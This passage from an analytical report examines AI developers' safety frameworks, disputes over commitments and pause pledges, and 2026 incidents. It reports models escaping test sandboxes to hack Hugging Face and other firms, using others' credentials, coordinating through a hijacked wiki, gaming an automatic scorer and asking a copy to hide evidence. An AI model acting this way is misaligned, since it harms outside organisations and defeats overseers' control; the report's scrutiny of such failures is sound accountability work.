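The re-examination moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is more stable, but it counts a vague mention of a change as no mention. An independent team of human coders might well arrive at different figures, although under every version of the coding, most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

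### Whether precise commitments weaken more often

Zhu didn't classify commitments by precision, so the published results can't show whether developers weakened precise commitments more often than vague ones. They do show that several developers removed numbers from their commitments. Google DeepMind removed "2x", and xAI dropped a limit on how often its models may lie in a test of honesty.

Within about a year of SaferAI's study, Naver and Anthropic also changed their commitments on how often they test, which SaferAI had scored highly for precision. Naver's 2026 framework replaced its testing schedule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. Anthropic had promised a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, and now promises risk reports every three to six months instead.

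These examples don't establish a pattern, because Zhu chose them to illustrate particular kinds of change. It is also easier to notice when a developer weakens a numerical commitment than a vague one. If Microsoft had promised to discuss its framework "regularly", it could have held half as many discussions without changing the text. A fair comparison would classify every commitment in the older versions as precise or vague, including those that stayed the same, and then count how many of each kind the developers weakened. This is possible because Zhu has released the coding sheet.

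### Broken promises and arguments about wording

Precise promises make it easier to see when a company has broken one. In August 2025, xAI said it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. (Gallagher wrote the article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies.) xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit, and in June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk.

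The number made the apparent breach obvious to anyone who compared two documents, but didn't prevent the release. The 49% score might mean that xAI had begun to take the limit seriously, or had trained the model just enough to pass.

Google's promises were harder for critics to test. Its framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later added that it had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this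 newer model, which would mean that the evaluations Google first cited were of the wrong model.

Google had also been slow to publish the model card for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public could use the model from March 2025, about three weeks before Google released the card. Google called the first release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model was generally available. The White House commitments required public reports on significant new models but set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late card didn't break them.

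### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out one of the required safeguards. The argument depends on two columns in one row of a table in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

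| Column | What OpenAI wrote about High cybersecurity capability |
|---|---|
| Associated risk | Models could automate and scale up cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that can get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. |
| Safeguards | Among others, "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use. |

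Safeguards against misalignment protect against a model that acts contrary to its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, to mean that a model that reaches High needs protections against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. The column contains no exception for models without long-range autonomy.

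OpenAI read the two columns together. In its view, protections against misalignment address the second risk, which arises only when a model also has long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so didn't need the protections. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report.

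A separate entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked category. This doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI could reply that the entry only concerns models that have long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better, because OpenAI could easily have written the condition there if it wanted one. OpenAI's reading does explain why the row mentions long-range autonomy at all. But even under that reading, OpenAI needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

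OpenAI wasn't sure whether the model had reached High in cybersecurity, so it assumed the model had. It also had no definitive test for autonomy, but in that case it concluded that the model lacked the ability, which meant OpenAI didn't have to add the extra safeguards.

California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the dispute could have become the law's first test. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it couldn't comment or confirm whether it was investigating. No court or regulator appears to have since decided whose reading was right. OpenAI has said it is confident it complied.

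The Midas Project renewed its complaint after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Those models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as its reason (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could work on its own for that long in February.

OpenAI's framework was precise enough for outsiders to identify a safeguard that seemed to be missing. They would have had much less to argue about if OpenAI had only promised "appropriate" safeguards. But the framework's wording still left room for OpenAI to defend itself, and nobody had the job of deciding what it meant before the release.

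### Pledges to pause

Several developers have promised to stop developing or releasing a model if it becomes too dangerous. These promises are among the strictest in any framework, and a company that kept one could lose a great deal if its competitors did not stop too.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", a change that Zhu classes as silent. Some narrower pledges remained, such as one to pause training if a new model matched one that needed stronger security and that security wasn't ready.

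The February 2026 version removed those too. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Gallagher reports two explanations from people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have to slow down, at great commercial cost. Karnofsky didn't believe this pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

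Karnofsky's explanation suggests that a precise, strict promise can make test results less trustworthy. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for a company that would lose money if it had. A looser commitment might make test results more honest, but it would also give the company less reason to act on them.

Anthropic was fairly candid about the 2026 change. It published a long explanation, and Zhu counts the removal of the pause pledges as announced. A score for candour could therefore have gone up while the policy became less strict. But Zhu found that the explanation didn't identify 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even by the lenient standard. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

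The law may also have given Anthropic a reason to keep its most detailed promises out of its legally binding document. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved some commitments on security audits from the main policy to the framework, where the wording is more general. A researcher who scored only one of the two documents could misjudge how precise Anthropic is.

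Other developers have also loosened their pledges. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" may matter less than it seems, because Meta had already instructed staff in its earlier framework to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. Google DeepMind now allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Axios reported in July 2026 that the AI Safety Index reviewers described changes like these at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving the goalposts".

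These clauses about competitors make one company's promise depend on what other companies do. This may be realistic, since a pause by one developer achieves less if the others continue. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful developer can weaken everyone's commitments.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's framework still required it to "halt further development" if a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. A model could reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had met the definition, but he told Nolan that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether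 the models had met it.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

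This is the best evidence that a pledge to pause can affect what a developer does. OpenAI reported high costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company that regarded its framework as publicity would have had little reason to announce that its model might be Critical.

However, OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. Some training and testing continued under stricter security rules, and OpenAI didn't make clear in its August announcement whether those rules met the Critical standard the pledge required. OpenAI had also not yet formally concluded that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that it wasn't yet required to halt. And it gave the attack on Hugging Face as another reason for slowing down, so it might have slowed down without any pledge.

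In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), this was because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly date back to 2023. That is a sensible reason to update old rules, but it also means OpenAI was rewriting the pledge at about the time the pledge first applied.

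## What developers' documents said before the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Around the start of the year, xAI's Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on a huge scale. All four companies had already published rules or policies on risk, so we can compare what they wrote with what happened.

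### What OpenAI had written

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, about two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. On containing its models, the point that later mattered most, OpenAI wrote, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means that models run in an isolated computing environment, with default limits on what can leave it. The sentence is only partly precise because it doesn't specify which systems it covers or who can make exceptions. It also appears in a list of protections against untrustworthy staff, not against models that might try to get out.

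As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's sentence was also true. The company ran the tests in a sandbox with restricted connections, but its agents found a way past the restrictions. An auditor who checked only that the sandbox existed would have confirmed the claim.

OpenAI also wrote that it monitors its environments continuously. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning hadn't been running on these security tests, although they covered many training runs and most internal coding. It estimated that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI had published a list of the activities these monitors covered, outsiders could have noticed that security tests weren't on it.

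It isn't clear that the framework applied. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but internal models only "in some cases", and the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The card reported that the new models had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the break-in, but in a smaller role than the research model, so the break-in doesn't prove the card wrong. It does show a general weakness of model cards, because the public may read nothing about a company's most dangerous model if the company never releases it.

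The card was a better guide where OpenAI was candid about bad behaviour. The company reported that Sol exceeded users' instructions more often than the previous model and reasoned more about how its work would be graded. In one case, Sol had used login credentials without permission. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence was partly to blame. In July, OpenAI's agents persisted with nearly impossible tasks, used other people's credentials and tried to fool the test's automatic scorer.

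METR, which assessed Sol before its release, had also described worrying incidents that OpenAI had shared with it (METR, 2026). In some, a model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

But warnings that match an event are easy to find afterwards. The card also covers biology, health advice and many other subjects, and OpenAI described the overall rates of misbehaviour as low. A reader in early July could reasonably have worried about Sol's conduct, but would have had no particular reason to expect an attack on another company.

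### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July. California's complaint refers to a different account, in which OpenAI learned of its agents' role from Hugging Face.

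In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and admitted that it had turned off some safeguards for the test. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It didn't mention that staff had seen earlier signs of trouble.

A 37-page technical report published on 26 August described those signs in full. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July after the agents' activity caused an outage. It then fixed some of the flaws and restarted the tests.

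The omission in July might have resulted from ignorance rather than concealment. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July investigation didn't know about the unauthorised message board that the agents were using to cooperate. A company can only be candid about what the people writing its statements know, so poor internal reporting can look to outsiders like a lack of candour.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were already demanding details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. OpenAI replied that it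 was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish the results.

The August report addressed some of this criticism. OpenAI disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment, which was embarrassing and would have been hard for outsiders to discover. It also disclosed that the agents had read 956 stored secrets inside the company. But Forlini points out that the report omits the instructions that researchers gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's account. OpenAI didn't respond to her question about the instructions.

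OpenAI had first said that the models in the attack were trying to get the test's solutions. It gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of what its agents had done. In a 91-page analysis, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so that it would accept them. OpenAI had asked the two organizations to study only the events of 7 to 13 July.

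The takeover of the German wiki became public without OpenAI's help. Outside researchers spotted in August that the agents had used the site in the spring to exchange messages, and Reuters reported it on 4 September (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). OpenAI at first said it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). By then the company had kept quiet about the incident for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

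In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. That statement could be true even if the company already knew about the wiki, and a careful reader would have noticed that it left room for less serious incidents.

### One disclosure leads to another

Anthropic began looking for break-ins of this kind only after OpenAI described one. Several incidents had happened before the announcement that led to their discovery.

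| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | A model from Anthropic breaks into an outside organisation, and nobody notices |
| Late May | OpenAI staff see agents using the internet without permission |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its own test records |
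| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins at three organisations |
| 4 August | OpenAI describes two more incidents, which outside testers had identified |
| Early August | Meta confirms that one of its models broke into another company's systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report on Hugging Face |
| 4 September | Reuters reveals the incident on the German wiki |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of these runs led to break-ins, four of them at the same organisation. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded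 that the company was real.

Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports covers how often it assesses its models, but not how it contains them during tests. The most precise statement on containment, that the models had no internet access, was in the instructions they were given for the test, and it was false. The models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, and neither company had checked whether the models were offline.

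Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of its search, found the three incidents by the second and notified the organisations it could reach three days later. It had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything, so without the search the break-ins might never have appeared in any incident record.

Anthropic also used the disclosure to defend itself. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models' values, and listed several ways they differed from OpenAI's. It emphasised that its newest model had stopped on its own, but admitted that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. It also reported that an older model had recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and had continued each time. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen praised the search and the quick disclosure, but was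 concerned that nobody seemed to have been watching the tests as they ran (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

Which company disclosed faster depends on the starting point. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack 10 days after the first break-in, while Anthropic took at least three months from the first break-in to disclose its earliest case. After identifying their models' role, OpenAI took one day to disclose it and Anthropic took six. OpenAI's staff had first seen agents on the internet about eight weeks before the company's announcement.

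Irregular was also involved in Meta's case. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits Mann's article with breaking the story, which Meta then confirmed, so Meta may not have disclosed the incident voluntarily. Rigsby, in *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test*, reports that Meta promised a full account after its investigation.

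Meta's commitment to "deploy with mitigations" did not cover this failure, which happened in a test and not in a product. Many commitments in safety frameworks have the same gap. They describe what a developer will do if a test finds a dangerous ability, on the assumption that the test itself is safe.

The two further incidents that OpenAI described on 4 August involved outside testers. One was another accidental internet connection at Irregular. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual transfers of data out of its own research systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. These testers could see failures that the developer might have missed.

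Anthropic urged other developers to search their records too. When a developer such as Google DeepMind or xAI hasn't published the results of a search, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, found something and didn't disclose it, or never looked. A developer could help them tell by publishing the number of test runs it has searched and the number of incidents it has found.

### Grok's sexualised images

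xAI's failure needed no search, because it happened in public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results, some of which appeared to show children.

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The wording was fairly clear and the rule was strict, but it was a rule for users. It didn't commit xAI to any particular filter, test or response time. The company's safety framework was mainly about other dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so even a perfect score on it would have told readers little about this risk.

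X restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, and five days later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations that month. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Elon Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Both statements could be true, since an image can be sexualised without nudity, but the group's estimate gives a much better idea of the scale.

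### The four cases side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant statement | Models run in a sandbox with restricted connections | Test instructions: no internet access | "Deploy with mitigations" | Users may not sexualise children or make pornographic likenesses |
| Precise? | Partly: doesn't list systems or exceptions | Yes | No: the phrase names no particular measure | Yes about users, no about safeguards |
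| Did it hold? | The sandbox existed but failed | No | Didn't apply to the test | No |
| Who found the failure? | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Unclear, but the press reported it first | Users and journalists |
| Time from first harm to disclosure | 10 days | At least three months | Unclear | None, because the images were public |
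| Missing from the first account | Warnings in May and June | Names of the organisations and most test records | Details that Meta promised for later | A count of the images |

Only OpenAI's and xAI's statements were commitments or rules that were public beforehand and dealt directly with the failure. Anthropic's was an instruction to a model. None of the companies in the table had made a very precise public promise about containment, so the four cases can't show whether precise promises prevent break-ins.

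The documents offer some support for the theory that companies become precise after an accident. In its May framework, OpenAI said it would report incidents "within the required deadlines", but it set no deadline of its own for stopping a dangerous test. In August, after the attack, it said that staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also specified which training runs and tests must have monitors. The attack would therefore have raised OpenAI's score for precision.

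### Two ways to read the record

Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest grades for safety frameworks in July 2026 and have also disclosed the most break-ins. A sceptic would say their detailed documents did not prevent basic mistakes, such as leaving a test connected to the internet or failing to act on an alert.

A defender of these companies would say that they look harder for failures and publish more of what they find. The organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't detected its models, so a less candid company could have said nothing.

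The defender has to explain why Anthropic searched its records only after a rival's disclosure, why OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki, and why Meta's case reached the public through a journalist. Candour seems to depend partly on what a company thinks others will discover. The sceptic's case is also limited, because we can't tell from two companies with long disclosed records how often other developers fail.

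The same outside team could settle much of this by searching every developer's test records the same way. If developers with detailed documents had as many break-ins per test run as the others, the sceptic would be right that the documents don't predict safety. If they had fewer, their longer public records would result from candour. The team would have to compare models of similar ability on similar tests, since a weak model may be harmless only because it can't break into anything.

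A developer that searches a few thousand runs and reports no incidents has told the public very little, because incidents may be too rare to appear in a sample that small. Anthropic found three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, and if incidents are independent of one another, a search of 10,000 runs would have only a 19% chance of finding any. A 95% chance would require searching about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic did.

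Irregular's records could provide a quicker comparison. Irregular tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all three developers have described accidental internet access in its tests. If it published how many of its clients' models had such access and how many of those attacked real systems, readers would learn about the failures of secretive clients as well as candid ones. Irregular would probably need its clients' consent, and the most secretive clients would have the least reason to give it.

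### What the European Commission has asked for

A regulator could demand such records, and the European Commission has begun to ask questions. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected organisations in the EU, Stanciuc reports.

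OpenAI has filed an incident report on the German wiki. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing and said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

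As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company over the break-ins. It said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, but an unreleased research model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

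## Testing published scores against harm and incident data

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have checked whether AI developers with higher disclosure scores have fewer incidents. The three tests below are therefore original calculations based on published grades, scores and lists of incidents.

### The closest published study

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares AI incidents with what companies told investors about AI. It uses 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that report to the SEC. AI models sorted the incidents and the risk warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

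For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether each company had named that type of risk before the incident and whether it named it in its next report.

| | Named before the incident | Not named before |
|---|---|---|
| Named afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not named afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies named the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mostly disclose harms that could cost them money.

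The study can't show whether disclosure predicts safety, because it starts from incidents, so its table leaves out any company that warned of a risk and then had no incident. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any sampled company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

One AI coder checked how specific the warnings were in a sample of 94 incidents where the company had already named the type of risk. It judged that in 46 of them, the warning described the kind of system involved. Tesla accounted for 26 of those, because it had warned investors about crashes with its Autopilot system switched on. At Alphabet, only five of 27 incidents had such a specific warning. Tesla's warnings were precise because its cars were already crashing, so their precision was a sign of danger.

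The study gives little support to the theory that companies become more precise after an accident. Of the 845 incidents in the first cell of the table, companies left the warning unchanged after 378 and made a change that added nothing about the risk after 368. They added something specific about the risk or the incident after only 89 (11%). Companies may behave differently in safety documents, which investors' lawyers are less likely to read.

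Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

### Openness grades and harm grades

The first test uses the July 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute graded companies on both information sharing and current harms. As before, tied companies get the average of their ranks.

| Developer | Information sharing | Rank | Current harms | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
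| Anthropic | B+ | 1 | B- | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | B- | 2.5 | C | 2.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | 2.5 | C | 2.5 | 0 |
| Meta | D+ | 4 | D- | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Z.ai | D | 6 | C- | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Alibaba | D | 6 | C- | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| xAI | D | 6 | F | 8.5 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek | D- | 8.5 | D- | 6.5 | 4 |
| Mistral | D- | 8.5 | F | 8.5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 21, so the rank correlation is 1 − 126/720, or 0.83. Adjusting for ties lowers it to 0.82. A correlation this strong would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

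The top three companies are in the same order in both rankings, so they add nothing to the sum of squared rank differences, 21. Without them, the sum is still 21 but covers only six companies, and the correlation falls to 0.32 after adjusting for ties. A correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The grades therefore separate the three leaders from the other companies, but they are little evidence of whether Meta's greater openness, for example, makes it safer than Alibaba.

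The harms grade also contains much more than harm. It covers nine indicators:

| Kind of evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Tests of models | Two Stanford benchmarks, the TrustLLM benchmark and a set from the Center for AI Safety |
| Safeguards | Protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards, watermarks on AI output, and user privacy |
| Record | Major safety incidents and how the company responded |
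| Policy | Military use |

Only one of the nine directly covers recorded incidents, and that one also gives credit for a good response. The Future of Life Institute reports that a reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

The harms grade also partly reflects openness. Reviewers praised Alibaba under current harms for its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", or openness about how its models misbehave. If candour raises both grades, they will correlate even if candour has no effect on safety.

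The same panel also gave both grades, and its members may grade a company they think well of generously in every category. That would make the information sharing grade correlate with all the others, and it does. Its rank correlation is 0.98 with safety frameworks, 0.93 with governance, 0.92 with risk assessment and 0.84 with existential safety. The correlation with current harms is the weakest of the five. A company that is good at everything would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased.

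One way to avoid the shared panel is to use openness scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a different team published in December 2025. It covers eight of these companies, and its rank correlation with the July harms grades is even higher, at 0.91. Among the five companies outside the top three, the correlation is 0.63, and one at least that high would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

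This result is the strongest evidence here that openness predicts safety. The scores came before the harms grades, and different people assigned the two. But large safety teams could explain the result, since they help a company answer questions and also help its models do well on benchmarks.

Companies that answered the institute's survey also scored higher on current harms. On a scale where a C is 2.0 and an F is 0, the five that completed it average 1.8, compared with 0.6 for the four that didn't. Five companies drawn at random from the nine would do this well about 4% of the time. However, the reviewers also used the survey answers as evidence for their grades.

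The institute itself calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give the public reassurances that don't match their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying.

### Disclosure scores and recorded incidents

The second test replaces the harms grade with a count of incidents. It uses the first 122 of the 148 entries in Atherton's list for May to July 2026. An entry counts toward a developer if the title names that developer or its product as the AI system involved. One entry names both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, so it counts for both companies. The count excludes incidents involving Waymo's robotaxis, which belong to Alphabet but have little to do with Google's documents on language models.

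Many of these entries describe older events. Only those dated 2026 came after the Transparency Index scores, so they are a fairer test of whether the scores predict later events.

| Developer | Transparency Index | All entries | Dated 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 |
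| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 5 | 5 |

Z.ai has no Transparency Index score and no entries, so it appears only in comparisons with the information-sharing grades.

The next table ranks developers from most incidents to fewest. A positive number means that developers who are more open have more recorded incidents, and a negative number means they have fewer. All the figures allow for ties.

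| Incidents counted | Transparency Index | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Dated 2026 | -0.01 | 0.53 |
| Dated 2026, without two that developers probably revealed | -0.02 | 0.53 |
| Dated 2026, only the five developers with an entry | -0.82 | -0.92 |
| Losses of control in tests that the developer announced itself | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The sign changes depending on which incidents and developers we include, so anyone who wanted a particular answer could find it in this table.

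The result depends most on how we treat DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Z.ai, which have no entries. If they really had no incidents, secretive companies look safe. If English-speaking editors and journalists missed their incidents, we should leave these four out, and then openness goes with fewer incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world, which supports the second explanation. But leaving them out reduces the sample to only five developers, and xAI strongly influences the result.

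The number of entries a company has also depends on who uses its products. Wan and colleagues found that developers selling mainly to businesses were the most open. If we add the other five companies they scored (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon and Midjourney), none of which has an entry, the correlation for 2026 entries falls from -0.01 to -0.21. IBM may well be careful, but few members of the public chat with its models, and a failure inside a bank's software is unlikely to make the news under IBM's name.

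There seem to be no comparable user figures for all these developers, so we can't properly adjust the number of entries for use. We can still work out how large a difference in use would change a comparison. OpenAI has 11 times as many entries as Anthropic, so its rate is lower if people use its products more than 11 times as much. For incidents dated 2026, xAI's rate would be as low as OpenAI's only if people used its products two and a half times as much as OpenAI's, which is very unlikely.

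To illustrate how much the adjustment could matter, suppose OpenAI has 20 units of use, Google and Meta have 10 each, and Anthropic and xAI have one each.

| Developer | Entries dated 2026 | Invented use | Entries per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Google | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Meta | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| xAI | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |

Dividing incidents by users weakens the correlation with the Transparency Index from -0.82 to -0.21, mainly because Anthropic's single incident counts for more. No user figures could fix the problem of developers with no entries, because their rate is zero however many users they have.

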